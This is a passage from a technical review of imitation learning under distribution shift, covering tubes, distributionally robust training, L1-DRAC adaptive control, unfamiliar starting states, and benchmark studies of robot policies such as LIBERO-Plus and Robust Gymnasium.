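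In the earlier example, the cart ran away under a steady push of 0.6 because its policy had no data beyond 1. The tube for this push has a half-width of 1.2, so training states drawn from it extend to 2.2. A policy that copies the expert over this range holds the cart at 1.2. The shift is as large as before, but the training data now cover the states the cart reaches. An adaptive layer instead cancels the push and returns the cart to the mark, where the original data suffice.

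### Are worst-case sets too cautious?

Gahlawat and colleagues object that methods based on bounded disturbances are too conservative, because these methods use only a disturbance's range and ignore how likely each value is. They also argue in the DRIP paper that simple descriptions of uncertainty, such as known bounds or Gaussian distributions, represent learned systems poorly.

The cart example supports the first objection. Gaussian pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 have no upper limit, so a designer must pick one. A limit of 0.3 gives a tube with a half-width of 0.6, but at any given moment the cart is within 0.30 of its planned path with 99% probability. The planner therefore keeps twice as far from walls as it would need to for a 1% risk at each moment.

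The tube covers the entire run as long as no push exceeds 0.3, and larger pushes occur about once in 370 steps. The 99% band applies to each moment separately, so over 1,000 steps the cart spends about ten outside it. Whether the tube's wider margin is wasteful depends on how serious a single collision would be.

Distributional methods also involve worst cases. The L1-DRAC radius has to cover every force that satisfies the growth conditions, including forces that never act on the actual machine. The theorem therefore does not establish whether the radius is tighter than a tube in a particular application, which has to be checked numerically.

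### Training against a set of distributions

Another option is to prepare the policy for many distributions during training. Kishan Panaganti and colleagues developed a distributionally robust form of behaviour cloning in 2023. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan place it within the framework of robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and input has a set of possible distributions for the next state instead of a single one. In its simplest form, distributionally robust training solves

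$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\nu}\,\|\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)\| ,$$

where $\mathcal B$ is an ambiguity set around the distribution of the training data.

If the set contains only reweighted versions of the recorded data, training puts more emphasis on rare states but provides no information about states missing from the data. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include new states, and someone must supply the expert's action for those states.

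Distributionally robust cloning measures disagreement with the expert, so a perfect copy of the expert has zero loss under every distribution in the set, even though it still settles at 0.2 on the sloping floor. The method can therefore prevent policy error in states a disturbance leads to, but it cannot make the policy handle the disturbance better than the expert would.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan combine this approach with L1-DRAC. Their training loss covers every distribution within a radius $\rho_L$ of each point on the expert's path. The radius is the sum of the L1-DRAC radius and a term $\rho_a$ for the known noise. They have no expert actions off the path, so they extrapolate them from the actions and derivatives on it. Without uncertainty, the radius is zero and the loss is the same as TaSIL's.

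A short calculation shows the effect. If the policy error near a point $x^\star$ on the path is $c+b(x-x^\star)$ and the extrapolation is exact, the worst-case average mismatch in action is

$$|c|+|b|\,\rho_L .$$

The radius weights the slope of the policy error, so a policy must match the expert's slope more closely when the unknown forces on the machine are larger.

The published radius contains $\rho_a$, but the proof bounds the square of the distance due to known noise by $\rho_a$, so the radius should contain $\sqrt{\rho_a}$. For the cart with random pushes of 0.1, the squared distance is 0.013 and the distance is 0.115, so the published constant would make the ball far too small. The L1-DRAC radius also depends on how the nominal model behaves under the learned policy, but training requires the radius before that policy exists. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan assume that a suitable value is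 available.

### Planning with an L1 certificate

Model predictive control can also work with distributions, by requiring the probability of a collision to stay below some level $\beta$ for every distribution in an ambiguity set. Hakobyan and colleagues point out that a controller measures only one state at each moment, so it cannot collect samples of the machine's state distribution to check that the set contains it. They use L1-DRAC to guarantee that it does.

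Their robot moves among obstacles whose positions are random. L1-DRAC supplies a radius $\rho_x$ for the robot, without samples, and sensor data supply a radius $\rho_z$ for the obstacles. The planner uses the sum $\rho=\rho_x+\rho_z$. Hakobyan and colleagues then convert the condition on infinitely many distributions into one on the nominal distribution alone. Let $D$ be the distance to a collision. In the fraction $\beta$ of nominal outcomes that come closest to a collision, the average of $D^{2p}$ must be at least

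$$\frac{\rho^{2p}}{\beta}.$$

An adversary may move probability between outcomes, as long as the total probability moved, weighted by distance to the power $2p$, is at most $\rho^{2p}$. The easiest way to cause collisions with probability $\beta$ is to move the outcomes that are already closest to collision. The plan meets the condition, and is safe, if even this would exceed the limit. With $p=1$, $\beta=0.05$ and $\rho=0.04$, the root-mean-square distance to collision in the closest 5% of outcomes must be at least 0.18, more than four times the radius $\rho$.

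If the planner finds a solution at a given step and the sensor data represent the obstacles well enough, the probability of a collision at that sampling time is at most $\beta$. The result does not cover the time between samples or guarantee that the planner will find a solution at the next step. It also assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot and that all unknown forces are matched.

Some of the mathematics needs repair, because Hakobyan and colleagues require only that the tracking controller be stable, whereas the L1-DRAC theorem requires contraction in Euclidean distance. Their robot has positions and velocities as its state and accelerations as its inputs. No linear feedback makes such a system contract in Euclidean distance, because two copies with equal velocities and different positions do not start to approach each other immediately. A weighted distance would solve this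 but would change the constants in the radius.

The formula for $\rho_z$ also shrinks too quickly as the number of samples $N$ grows, because it appears to omit a root of order $2p$. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be in either of two places a metre apart. After 100 observations, the estimated probabilities are typically off by 5 percentage points. Moving that much probability by one metre gives a $W_2$ distance of $\sqrt{0.05}=0.22$ metres. With 10,000 observations, the distance is still 0.07 metres, so it shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$. The formula gives $N^{-1/2}$ for $p=1$ and a two-dimensional position.

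In simulations with unknown forces and noise, Hakobyan and colleagues ran the planner 100 times on each of four courses. Without the adaptive layer, between 8% and 86% of runs failed. With it, no runs failed on three courses and 1% failed on the fourth, where the planner had failed in 2% of runs even on the nominal model. A failure could be a collision, a step without a feasible plan or a numerical breakdown. In successful runs, the average tracking cost with the layer was 7% to 20% higher than on the nominal model.

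These results support the adaptive layer more than the certificate. Hakobyan and colleagues started with the certified radius and tuned it to balance caution against performance, ending with values of 0.02 to 0.04. If a tuned radius is smaller than the certified one, the safety theorem no longer applies. The planner also used 40 samples, so it estimated the closest 5% of outcomes from two of them.

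## Proofs about unfamiliar starting states

A machine can be outside its training data from the first step, like the cart that starts at 3. *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation* (Pignat and Calinon, 2019) lists different initial conditions, along with modelling errors and perturbations, among the reasons a robot with a copied policy leaves the demonstrated states.

Initial-state ambiguity takes three forms. With changed starts, the distribution of starting states differs from the one in the demonstrations by a known amount, as when a warehouse robot gets a new charging dock. With unknown starts, nobody knows the new distribution. With misread starts, the machine may begin in a familiar state, but its sensors measure that state incorrectly.

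### How a difference in starting state fades

Suppose that the expert controls the nominal model and that this loop contracts at rate $\lambda$. Let one run start at $\xi_1$ with an extra input $\varsigma$, and another at $\xi_2$ without one. In the DRIP paper, Gahlawat and colleagues prove that

$$\|x_t(\xi_1;\varsigma)-x_t(\xi_2;0)\|\le e^{-\lambda_\theta t/2}\,\|\xi_1-\xi_2\|+\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_\theta t}}{\theta\lambda_\theta}}\ \sup_s\|\varsigma_s\|,\qquad \lambda_\theta=2\lambda-\theta\Delta_g^2 .$$

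The designer may choose any $\theta$ between 0 and $2\lambda/\Delta_g^2$. With $\lambda=\Delta_g=1$, choosing $\theta=1$ makes the starting difference fade at rate 0.5 and multiplies input errors by at most 1. Choosing $\theta=0.1$ raises the rate to 0.95 but also raises the multiplier to 2.3. This trade-off comes from the proof rather than the machine, because the simpler inequality $de/dt\le-\lambda e+\Delta_g\|\varsigma\|$ gives both a rate of 1 and a multiplier of 1.

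The Wasserstein distance between two starting distributions fades in the same way. Without noise, it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

However, no controller can reduce the distance at time zero. The total imitation gap is a maximum over the whole run, including time zero, so it is at least the $W_1$ distance between the two starting distributions.

### What the learned policy inherits

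The fading result describes the expert's loop. The TaSIL theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues compares the learner and expert from the same start, so the term for a starting difference drops out. Their stability property covers only starts in the bounded set the demonstrations come from, and its local version covers only input errors up to some limit $\eta$. When the state is 3, the policy that levels off applies −0.5 where the expert would apply −1.5. This error of 1 may well exceed $\eta$.

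Smoothness extends the guarantee a little way beyond the data. Suppose the learned policy matches the expert's action and slope along a demonstrated path, and neither policy's slope changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. At distance $g$ from the path, the policy error is then at most $Lg^2$, so the cart's distance from the path satisfies

$$g'\le 0.5\,g+L\,g^2 .$$

This shrinks whenever $g<0.5/L$. With $L=1$, the cart returns to the path from any start less than 0.5 away, and with $L=0.25$, from any start less than 2 away. Matching only the actions along a single path gives no such margin. The policy error could then grow at twice the steepest slope allowed, which is a rate of at least 1 per unit of distance because the expert's slope is 0.5. The policy that levels off has no such margin either, because its slope jumps at 1.

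Pignat and Calinon take a different approach and estimate how uncertain the policy is in each state. The computer averages the policy's command with that of a back-up controller, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. In their model, a single Gaussian component multiplies the variance of the command by

$$\frac{\nu+D^2}{\nu+d} ,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the data in standard deviations, $d$ is the number of state variables, and $\nu$ grows with the number of observations. For demonstrations spread evenly between −1 and 1, a cart at 3 has $D^2=27$. With $\nu=4$, the variance there is 7.75 times its value at the mark. With $\nu=1{,}000$, it is only 1.03 times as large, because a component fitted to many points treats its linear trend as well established everywhere. Pignat and Calinon also offer a version with a Dirichlet process prior, which makes the policy revert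 to a preset distribution of commands far from the data. The back-up controller still has to bring the machine home.

### Overlap and distance

In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford used a ratio to measure how much the distribution of starting states differs between training and operation. In its simplest form, this mismatch coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of any starting state's probability in operation to its probability in training. The average of any non-negative cost over the operating starts is then at most $C$ times its average over the training starts.

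Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning and compares the training starts $\mu$ with the states $d^\star$ that an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ visits in operation:

$$\eta(\pi^\star)-\eta(\pi)\le\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_x\frac{d^\star(x)}{\mu(x)} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the discounted return, scaled by $1-\gamma$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average one-step improvement any policy could make on $\pi$ in the states that $\pi$ visits when it starts from $\mu$. The designer chooses $\mu$, and spreading it over a wide range of states keeps the ratio finite.

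The coefficient and the Wasserstein distance can rank the same changes very differently. The table compares several operating distributions with demonstrations that start uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Starts in operation | Mismatch coefficient | $W_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Uniform between 0.9 and 1 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Always exactly 0.3 | infinite | 0.65 |
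| Uniform between −1.1 and 1.1 | infinite | 0.06 |

A cart that always starts near 1 starts where the demonstrations have data, although its distribution of starting states is far from theirs. A slightly wider range of starts is close to theirs in distance but includes states without data. The coefficient is therefore more informative when the policy may fail outside its data, and the distance is more informative when the loop contracts everywhere. A flaw of the coefficient is that it is infinite for a cart that always starts at 0.3, because a uniform distribution gives any single point zero probability.

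### Carrying an ambiguity set forward

When the starting state is unknown, a designer can record some starting states and define a Wasserstein ball around their empirical distribution. *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* (Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022) shows how the dynamics change this ball. An invertible transformation turns it into another ambiguity set of the same general kind, with a distance adapted to the transformation. Multiplying every state by $a$ multiplies the Wasserstein radius by $|a|$.

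They also show the problems with two shortcuts. Moving the centre of the ball without changing its radius understates the ambiguity if the machine doubles every state, and overstates it if the machine sends every state to zero. Multiplying the radius by the largest stretch factor is safe for the ordinary Wasserstein distance but can make the ball larger than necessary. If a machine stretches one direction tenfold and flattens the rest, the enlarged ball still allows for ambiguity in the flattened directions, where none remains.

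When an independent disturbance also has an uncertain distribution, the radii add. For the cart, with radius $r_t$ for the state and $r_w$ for the disturbance, this gives

$$r_{t+1}=|a|\,r_t+r_w .$$

The table starts from a radius of 1. The expert's factor is 0.5 on the nominal model and 1.1 on $x'=1.6x+u$.

| Factor $a$ | Disturbance radius $r_w$ | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
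| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.225 | 0.201 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.100 | 1.210 | 1.611 | 2.594 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.200 | 1.420 | 2.221 | 4.187 |

Ambiguity about the initial state soon matters less than ambiguity about the disturbance if the dynamics are contracting. Without contraction, the ambiguity ball keeps growing even when the disturbance is known perfectly.

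*Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) applies the linear results to trajectory planning and to computing which states a machine can reach. A learned policy usually makes the loop nonlinear. For nonlinear systems with additive noise, *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) constructs balls around Gaussian mixtures that provably contain the true distribution, over finite and infinite horizons.

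Even a small Wasserstein ball contains distributions with a few very distant starts. Moving a fraction $q$ of the starts by a distance $R$ adds at most $qR^2$ to the squared $W_2$ distance, so a ball of radius $r$ allows a fraction $(r/R)^2$ to move that far. With a radius of 0.1, 1% of starts can move by 1, or 0.01% can move by 10. No bounded set of training states covers every distribution in the ball, so the designer needs to know how far out the policy still works.

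### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a controlled machine returns to its target. On the true system $x'=1.2x+u$, the uncontrolled state moves outward by $0.2x$ each step, so a policy that never applies more than 0.5 can push the cart back only while $x$ is below 2.5. The cart needs 15 steps to get back below 1 if it starts at 2.4, and it never returns if it starts at 2.6.

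The region is specific to one policy, one machine and one set of conditions. The same policy brings the cart back from any distance on the nominal model, but on the true system the region's edge is at 2.5, and a steady outward push of 0.1 moves it in to 2.

Engineers usually estimate the region with a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. They look for a level $c$ such that $V$ decreases at each step from every state with $V<c$ except the target. A machine that starts in one of these states stays among them and, under standard continuity conditions, approaches the target. For the cart, $V=x^2$ gives the exact limit of 2.5, but with more state variables the method often finds only part of the region.

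Such an estimate makes the Wasserstein ball useful. If the demonstrations start within 1 of the mark and the region extends to 2.5, a start must move by at least 1.5 to leave the region. If the ball has a radius of 0.1, at most 0.44% of starts can move that far.

Researchers have also learned stability certificates of this kind from data. In the L1-DRAC paper, Gahlawat and colleagues note that one such result covers unseen starting states only if they come from the training distribution. A learned certificate can therefore be unreliable outside its training distribution, just like the policy it is meant to check.

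### Demonstrations from wider starts

The direct remedy is to start the demonstrations farther out. If they begin anywhere between −3 and 3, the training data include the expert's correct response at 3. But a good expert moves the cart out of the outer region quickly. From 3, the cart moves to 1.5 and then to 0.75, so in demonstrations of ten states each, only 10% of the data lie beyond ±1. Cutting each demonstration to its first two states raises that share to 50%, which favours many short demonstrations over a few long ones.

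Covering a wide starting region also takes more demonstrations as the number of state variables grows. Tripling the range of four variables makes the region 81 times larger, so only one in 81 demonstrations starts in the original region. But wide starts can cover directions that the control input barely affects, which the noise injection of Zhang and colleagues cannot do.

### Misread starts

Suppose the cart is at 1 but its sensor reads 1.1. The first input is −0.55 instead of −0.5, which puts the cart 0.05 off the expert's path. If later readings are correct, this error halves at every step. If the controller instead plans the whole run from the first reading, the cart ends up at −0.1. With feedback, the cart still approaches −0.1 if every reading is 0.1 too high, so a starting error fades only if later measurements are better.

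L1-DRAC's predictor also needs a starting state. Gahlawat and colleagues use the true state to simplify the analysis, but say this is not strictly necessary. A calculation with the settings of Hakobyan and colleagues supports this claim. If only the predictor's starting state is wrong, by $e$, the adaptation law produces a false force estimate of about $860e$ for one millisecond. After filtering, the correction moves a machine like the cart by a total of $0.86e$, and the policy's feedback then removes this error.

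*High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) handles starting states whose distribution is unknown and whose measurements are inaccurate. It builds ambiguity sets without knowing the distributions of the starting state, the disturbances or the measurement noise. Classical Kalman filtering assumes known Gaussian distributions for the starting state and the disturbances, so the method instead estimates the state in each recorded run with an observer, a copy of the model continually corrected with measurements. The radius of an ambiguity set must allow for both the limited number of runs and the observers' errors, and collecting more runs reduces only the part due to the limited number of runs.

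### The starting distance in the L1-DRAC bound

The DRIP paper allows an arbitrary starting distribution in operation, but the starting distance is not among the arguments of the constant in its theorem on uncertainty. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the uncertainty part of the gap at time zero equals the average distance between the paired starts, and moving every start far enough away would push that distance above any constant fixed in advance.

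The L1-DRAC paper includes the starting distance $\alpha$, and its conditions imply $\varrho_r>\alpha$. The published bound therefore covers any starting distribution whose distance from the nominal one has a known finite upper limit. For a failure probability of 1%, that distance involves sixth moments. Starts that follow a Student $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom have an infinite sixth moment, so the theorem gives no bound for them. Because DRIP allows any coupling of the starts, $\alpha$ must also measure the distance under the chosen coupling, which can exceed the Wasserstein distance.

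The bound also retains some of the starting distance indefinitely. For the idealised reference controller, the radius after time $t$ satisfies

$$\hat\varrho_r^{\,2}\ \ge\ e^{-2\lambda t}\alpha^2+\kappa\,\varrho_r^2 ,$$

with further terms for forces and noise. The first term fades, but $\varrho_r^2$ had to exceed $\alpha^2/(1-\kappa)$ from the outset. The later radius therefore always exceeds $\alpha\sqrt{\kappa/(1-\kappa)}$, which is a third of the starting distance for $\kappa=0.1$ and all of it for $\kappa=0.5$. Restarting the argument at a later time might tighten the bound, but the theorem assumes that the filter starts from zero.

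Knowing how far away the cart starts does not make the policy reliable there. Suppose the cart starts at 3 on the nominal model, without disturbances, under the policy whose output drops to zero beyond 1. DRIP relies on L1-DRAC to correct the entire gap, but L1-DRAC makes no correction because a policy error leaves no residual, so the cart stays at 3. TaSIL has no data there. The theorem excludes this case only by requiring contraction, which neither TaSIL nor L1-DRAC ensures. The designer has to ensure a safe return in some other way, such as demonstrations from a wider range of starting states, a verified region of attraction or a policy whose form guarantees contraction.

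## Simulations that switch the sources on one at a time

In a simulator, an experimenter can run the same policy twice from the same start and change only the wind, so any difference between the two runs is an effect of the wind. But published simulations vary widely in how much they isolate each source, and several switch on two or three at once.

### The DRIP test

Gahlawat and colleagues tested DRIP on an artificial system with four state variables and four inputs. In slightly simplified notation, it moves according to

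$$dX=\big[-0.05X+0.25\,(u-h(X))+\Lambda_\mu(X)\big]dt+\Lambda_\sigma(X)\,dW ,$$

where $h$ is a known neural network. The unknown force pushes each variable by $0.1+0.05\|X\|$, and the random kicks on each variable have strength $0.1+0.05\sqrt{\|X\|}$. The expert cancels $h$ and adds a stabilising feedback $-Kx$. (The printed signs would double $h$ instead of cancelling it, which is presumably a misprint.)

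The TaSIL policy learned from 20 expert trajectories on the nominal model. Gahlawat and colleagues then simulated 100 runs to compare the policy without uncertainty, with uncertainty, and with both uncertainty and the L1-DRAC adaptive layer. The policy behaved as predicted without uncertainty but lost stability when uncertainty was present. Adding L1-DRAC restored stability and kept the imitation gap bounded. Gahlawat and colleagues plot the results but don't give numerical values for the size of the gap.

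Every unknown force in this test is matched, because each variable has its own input. This is the easiest case for L1-DRAC. When some forces are unmatched, its theorem relies on the machine's own contraction to outweigh them.

Running the expert itself on the uncertain system would have helped to explain the instability. Suppose that $K$ multiplies the state by a single number $k$, and ignore the random kicks. The unknown force acts equally on all four variables, so its strength in that direction is 0.2 plus 0.1 per unit of distance from the origin. The damping and the expert's feedback pull back by $0.05+0.25k$ per unit. With $k=1$, the expert would settle at a distance of 1 from the origin. With $k=0.2$ or less, even the expert would diverge, and so would a perfect copy. Gahlawat and colleagues do not give $K$. If the feedback was weak, no imitation method could have kept the system stable,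 but if it was strong, policy error must have contributed, perhaps because the learned policy reproduced $h$ badly away from the training paths.

The test also leaves out behaviour cloning plus L1-DRAC, which would show whether matching derivatives still matters once the adaptive layer is running. The force and the kicks came on together, and no run changed only the starting states. Policy error, the force, the kicks, unfamiliar starts and the adaptive layer can each be on or off, and the test covers three of the 32 combinations.

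Gahlawat and colleagues consider it an advantage that DRIP does not need domain randomisation, the practice of training a policy in a simulator whose physical parameters vary from run to run. The comparison did not include a policy trained this way, so the test does not show whether the separate layer is better than domain randomisation.

### A drone at the edge of a forbidden region

The simulation by Aboudonia and Hovakimyan has a fourth condition, in which the training accounts for uncertainty and safety. Their drone weighs 1 kg and flies anticlockwise around a circle of radius 0.8 m. A conventional controller stabilises it, and the learned policy adjusts that controller's target position and heading ten times a second. The policy is a small neural network trained on ten expert trajectories of 150 points each. The drone must not go beyond 0.8 m in the $x$ or $y$ direction.

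This is the loss that covers a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal B_k$ of radius $\rho_L$ around each of the expert's states $x_k$. In full, it reads

$$\sum_{j=0}^{1}\ \max_k\ \sup_{\nu\in\mathcal B_k}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}\big\|\partial^j\pi(y)-\partial^j\pi^\star(y)\big\| .$$

The $j=0$ term compares actions, and the $j=1$ term compares their derivatives. In practice, we can search for the worst case by moving sample states in directions that increase the mismatch, with a penalty on how far they move. Because the expert's actions off the path are linear extrapolations, their slope is the same everywhere in the ball. The loss therefore also penalizes curvature in the policy near the path, even where the real expert's rule is curved.

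A second term penalises policies that come too close to the forbidden region. Let $z_k$ be the next nominal state if the policy acts at $x_k$, and let each of the $n_c$ boundaries have the form $c_j^\top x\le d_j$. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{j,k}\max\Big(0,\ c_j^\top z_k-d_j+\frac{\|c_j\|\,\rho_L}{\sqrt{\delta_s/n_c}}\Big),$$

where $\delta_s$ is the acceptable risk and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The fraction is a safety margin. Within a ball of radius $\rho_L$, a share $\delta$ of the outcomes can move by at most $\rho_L/\sqrt\delta$, and dividing the risk between the boundaries gives the formula. With two boundaries and a risk of 5%, the margin is $6.3\,\rho_L$, so a radius of 2 cm would keep the drone about 13 cm from each boundary. Inside the margin the penalty rises gradually, which means that training can still trade some safety for closer imitation.

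The radius in the L1-DRAC theorem depends on the learned policy, so the theorem cannot supply it before training. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan leave this circularity to future work and choose $\rho_L$ empirically, so the margin in their simulation is not certified.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan simulated standard TaSIL without uncertainty, standard TaSIL with uncertainty, standard TaSIL plus L1-DRAC, and the new policy plus L1-DRAC. Uncertainty pulled the standard policy away from the circle, and adding L1-DRAC brought it closer again. Only the new policy avoided the forbidden region, by cutting inside the circle on the side near the boundaries. They show the flight paths but give no violation rates.

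The first three conditions had little chance of succeeding, because a circle of radius 0.8 m touches both boundaries and any outward deviation at those two points takes the drone into the forbidden region. The standard policy entered it even without uncertainty. An expert that flew a 0.7 m circle would have been a stronger comparison. The fourth condition adds both the robust loss and the safety penalty, so the penalty alone could account for the avoidance.

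The adaptive layer's settings probably limited its contribution. The unknown pushes oscillated at 3 to 4 radians per second, and the filter had a bandwidth of 5 per second. Even with a perfect estimate of the push, this filter leaves 51% of the push's amplitude uncancelled at 3 radians per second and 62% at 4. The bandwidth of 50 that Hakobyan and colleagues used would leave 6% to 8%. A faster filter might have kept the drone much closer to the circle, but it would also have passed on more of the random noise.

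### Five components that can change

Wibowo and colleagues divide each step of a reinforcement learning policy's interaction with its environment into five components: the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism that turns a state into a measurement, the policy's implementation, the dynamics and the reward. Under their definition, a distribution shift requires a change in at least one component.

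Their starting-state component matches initial-state ambiguity, but disturbances and model error both fall under dynamics. The observation mechanism covers faulty sensors, which the DRIP analysis leaves out. Implementation covers changes such as rounding a policy's outputs so that the policy runs on cheaper hardware.

The list does not include policy error in the imitation-learning sense. A reinforcement-learning policy changes as it learns, so the machine visits different states. Wibowo and colleagues regard this as a consequence of learning, because the rules that generate the interaction stay the same. They take the same view of the gap between a fixed set of recordings and the states a learned policy visits.

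In the cart example, a policy with a constant error of 0.1 settles at 0.2, while the expert's demonstrations gather around 0. Researchers in imitation learning call this a policy-induced shift. Wibowo and colleagues would not call it a shift, because the floor, the starting states and the sensor are the same as in the demonstrations. They would call it a shift if a correct policy acquired the same error when an engineer rounded its numbers to fit a smaller chip. Both definitions are consistent, but a method described as robust to distribution shift may have been tested on quite different problems depending on which definition its designers used.

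To compare the components, Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and continued training. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
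| Start: right side of the grid instead of the bottom | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| Observation: view displaced by one square | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Implementation: rounded outputs | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Dynamics: obstacles move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Reward: different penalties and prizes | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

DQN did best when the obstacles began to move, A2C when the start changed and PPO when the view was displaced. The best algorithm therefore depended on which component changed, and it also depended on the measure. When outputs were rounded, DQN had the highest average, but PPO came first on a combined score proposed by Wibowo and colleagues, which includes speed of recovery and final performance.

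Because the unchanged runs serve as a control, these results can be read as causal effects. DQN's reported averages imply that it would have succeeded in about 99% of the later episodes without any change. Displacing the view therefore lowered its success rate by about 55 percentage points, the new start by 44, the new reward by 25, the moving obstacles by 19 and the rounding by 13. These figures apply only to the particular changes tested. They do not show that changes to observation are generally more harmful than changes to dynamics, because displacing the view by one square and moving the obstacles by one square have no common scale.

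With only five runs, the results varied widely, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between algorithms are small compared with this variation. PPO was still improving when its view was displaced, which may be why its success rate then rose.

Smoothing also hides the immediate effect. Each success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 2 percentage points. The reported immediate change for DQN after the new start is exactly −2 points, the largest drop possible. The experiment therefore barely measures the immediate effect, which is the one that matters for a controller that does not keep learning in operation.

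Wibowo and colleagues cite evidence on fixed policies from RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark of visual changes. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the methods PIE-G and SGQN succeeded in about 86% and 89% of attempts at the end of training, figures that Wibowo and colleagues read off published curves. Under the harder colour changes, PIE-G fell to 60% and SGQN to 32%. Under the harder changes of camera view, SGQN did better, at 51% compared with 16% for PIE-G.

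They also looked at eleven selected studies of robustness and adaptation and found none that had tested a change in the observation mechanism or the implementation.

### Noise in measurements and inputs

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets users switch on a more general set of disturbances in more than 60 simulated tasks, from walking robots to robot hands. Users can disturb the policy's observations, its rewards, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and it can act at every step or only occasionally. Changes to the environment can affect the robot's own body, such as the length of its torso, or outside conditions such as wind and gravity.

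In one experiment, PPO was trained without noise on the running robot HalfCheetah, and Gaussian noise was then added to either the measurements or the actions. Wibowo and colleagues list these average returns:

| Noise during the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,751 | 0% |
| In the measurements | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| In the measurements | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
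| In the actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| In the actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

The policy performed much better with noise in its actions, a random matched disturbance, than with wrong measurements. This comparison also needs care, because a standard deviation of 0.1 does not mean the same thing for a joint's speed as for a motor command.

Gu and colleagues also trained policies with the noise present. Performance still fell as the noise grew, but more slowly than for policies trained without noise. This supports the argument for varied training, at least for random noise. In a related test in a clean environment, policies trained with noisy rewards did better than the policy trained without noise, by 18% at the lower noise level and 10% at the higher one.

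OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, still performed significantly worse when wind and gravity varied during both training and testing than when they stayed constant. A variable environment may be harder even for the best possible policy. The experiment did not include a controller that knew the current wind and gravity, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better method could recover. Wind and gravity also varied together, so their effects cannot be separated.

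### Unfamiliar starting poses

The most extensive simulated evidence on starting states comes from robot arms that follow written instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The models succeed on most tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. Fei and colleagues changed one of seven factors at a time: the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects, the camera's position, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction, or noise in the images. The full benchmark has 10,030 variants. For the starting pose, they randomly changed the joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians.

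None of the seven factors changes the physics, so the arm never carries an unexpected weight and nothing pushes it. In the terms used for the cart, LIBERO-Plus tests unfamiliar starts and misleading measurements, but not model error or disturbances.

Changing the robot's starting pose caused some of the worst failures. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models in 2025, succeeded on 97.1% of the original tasks, 85.8% when the lighting changed and 37.2% when the starting pose changed. Extra objects on the table had little effect on several models, but these models failed much more often when the object they had to pick up was in a new place. Fei and colleagues infer that the models had memorised positions.

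Newer models do far better. The table combines results from Fei and colleagues with later results from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces another robot model. The version of OpenVLA-OFT in the table was trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Starting pose | Camera | Lighting | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 85.0% | 53.6% |
| π0, rerun | 91.3% | 40.8% | 61.0% | 89.3% | 69.4% |
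| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 21.7% | 55.6% | 92.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on varied scenes | not given | 30.3% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% | 23.4% | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 85.7% |

The ΔWAM model succeeded on 87.8% of all variants, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM, the design it builds on. It predicts how the scene will change as well as what the arm should do. During training, a separate model estimates how the future would differ after eight slightly altered versions of the expert's action, and the loss gives extra weight to errors along those differences. The weighting therefore depends on how the action affects the future, unlike TaSIL, which uses the derivative of the action with respect to the state. The comparison with Fast-WAM does not establish how much of the gain came from this weighting.

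Sensitivity to starting poses is hard to treat as a fixed property of imitation learning because it varies between models. Even the two entries for π0, nominally the same model, differ by 35 percentage points on this factor.

The retrained OpenVLA-OFT bears on the dispute over varied training. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and trained the model further on them. Success rose by 37 percentage points under camera changes but by only 9 under pose changes. If the new demonstrations varied the pose as much as the camera, the gap may be due to how long each change lasts. A moved camera affects every image in a demonstration, while an unusual pose affects only the beginning because the expert soon brings the arm back to familiar positions. The cart's expert similarly leaves the outer region within a step or two. Training on more short demonstrations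 from unusual poses would test this explanation.

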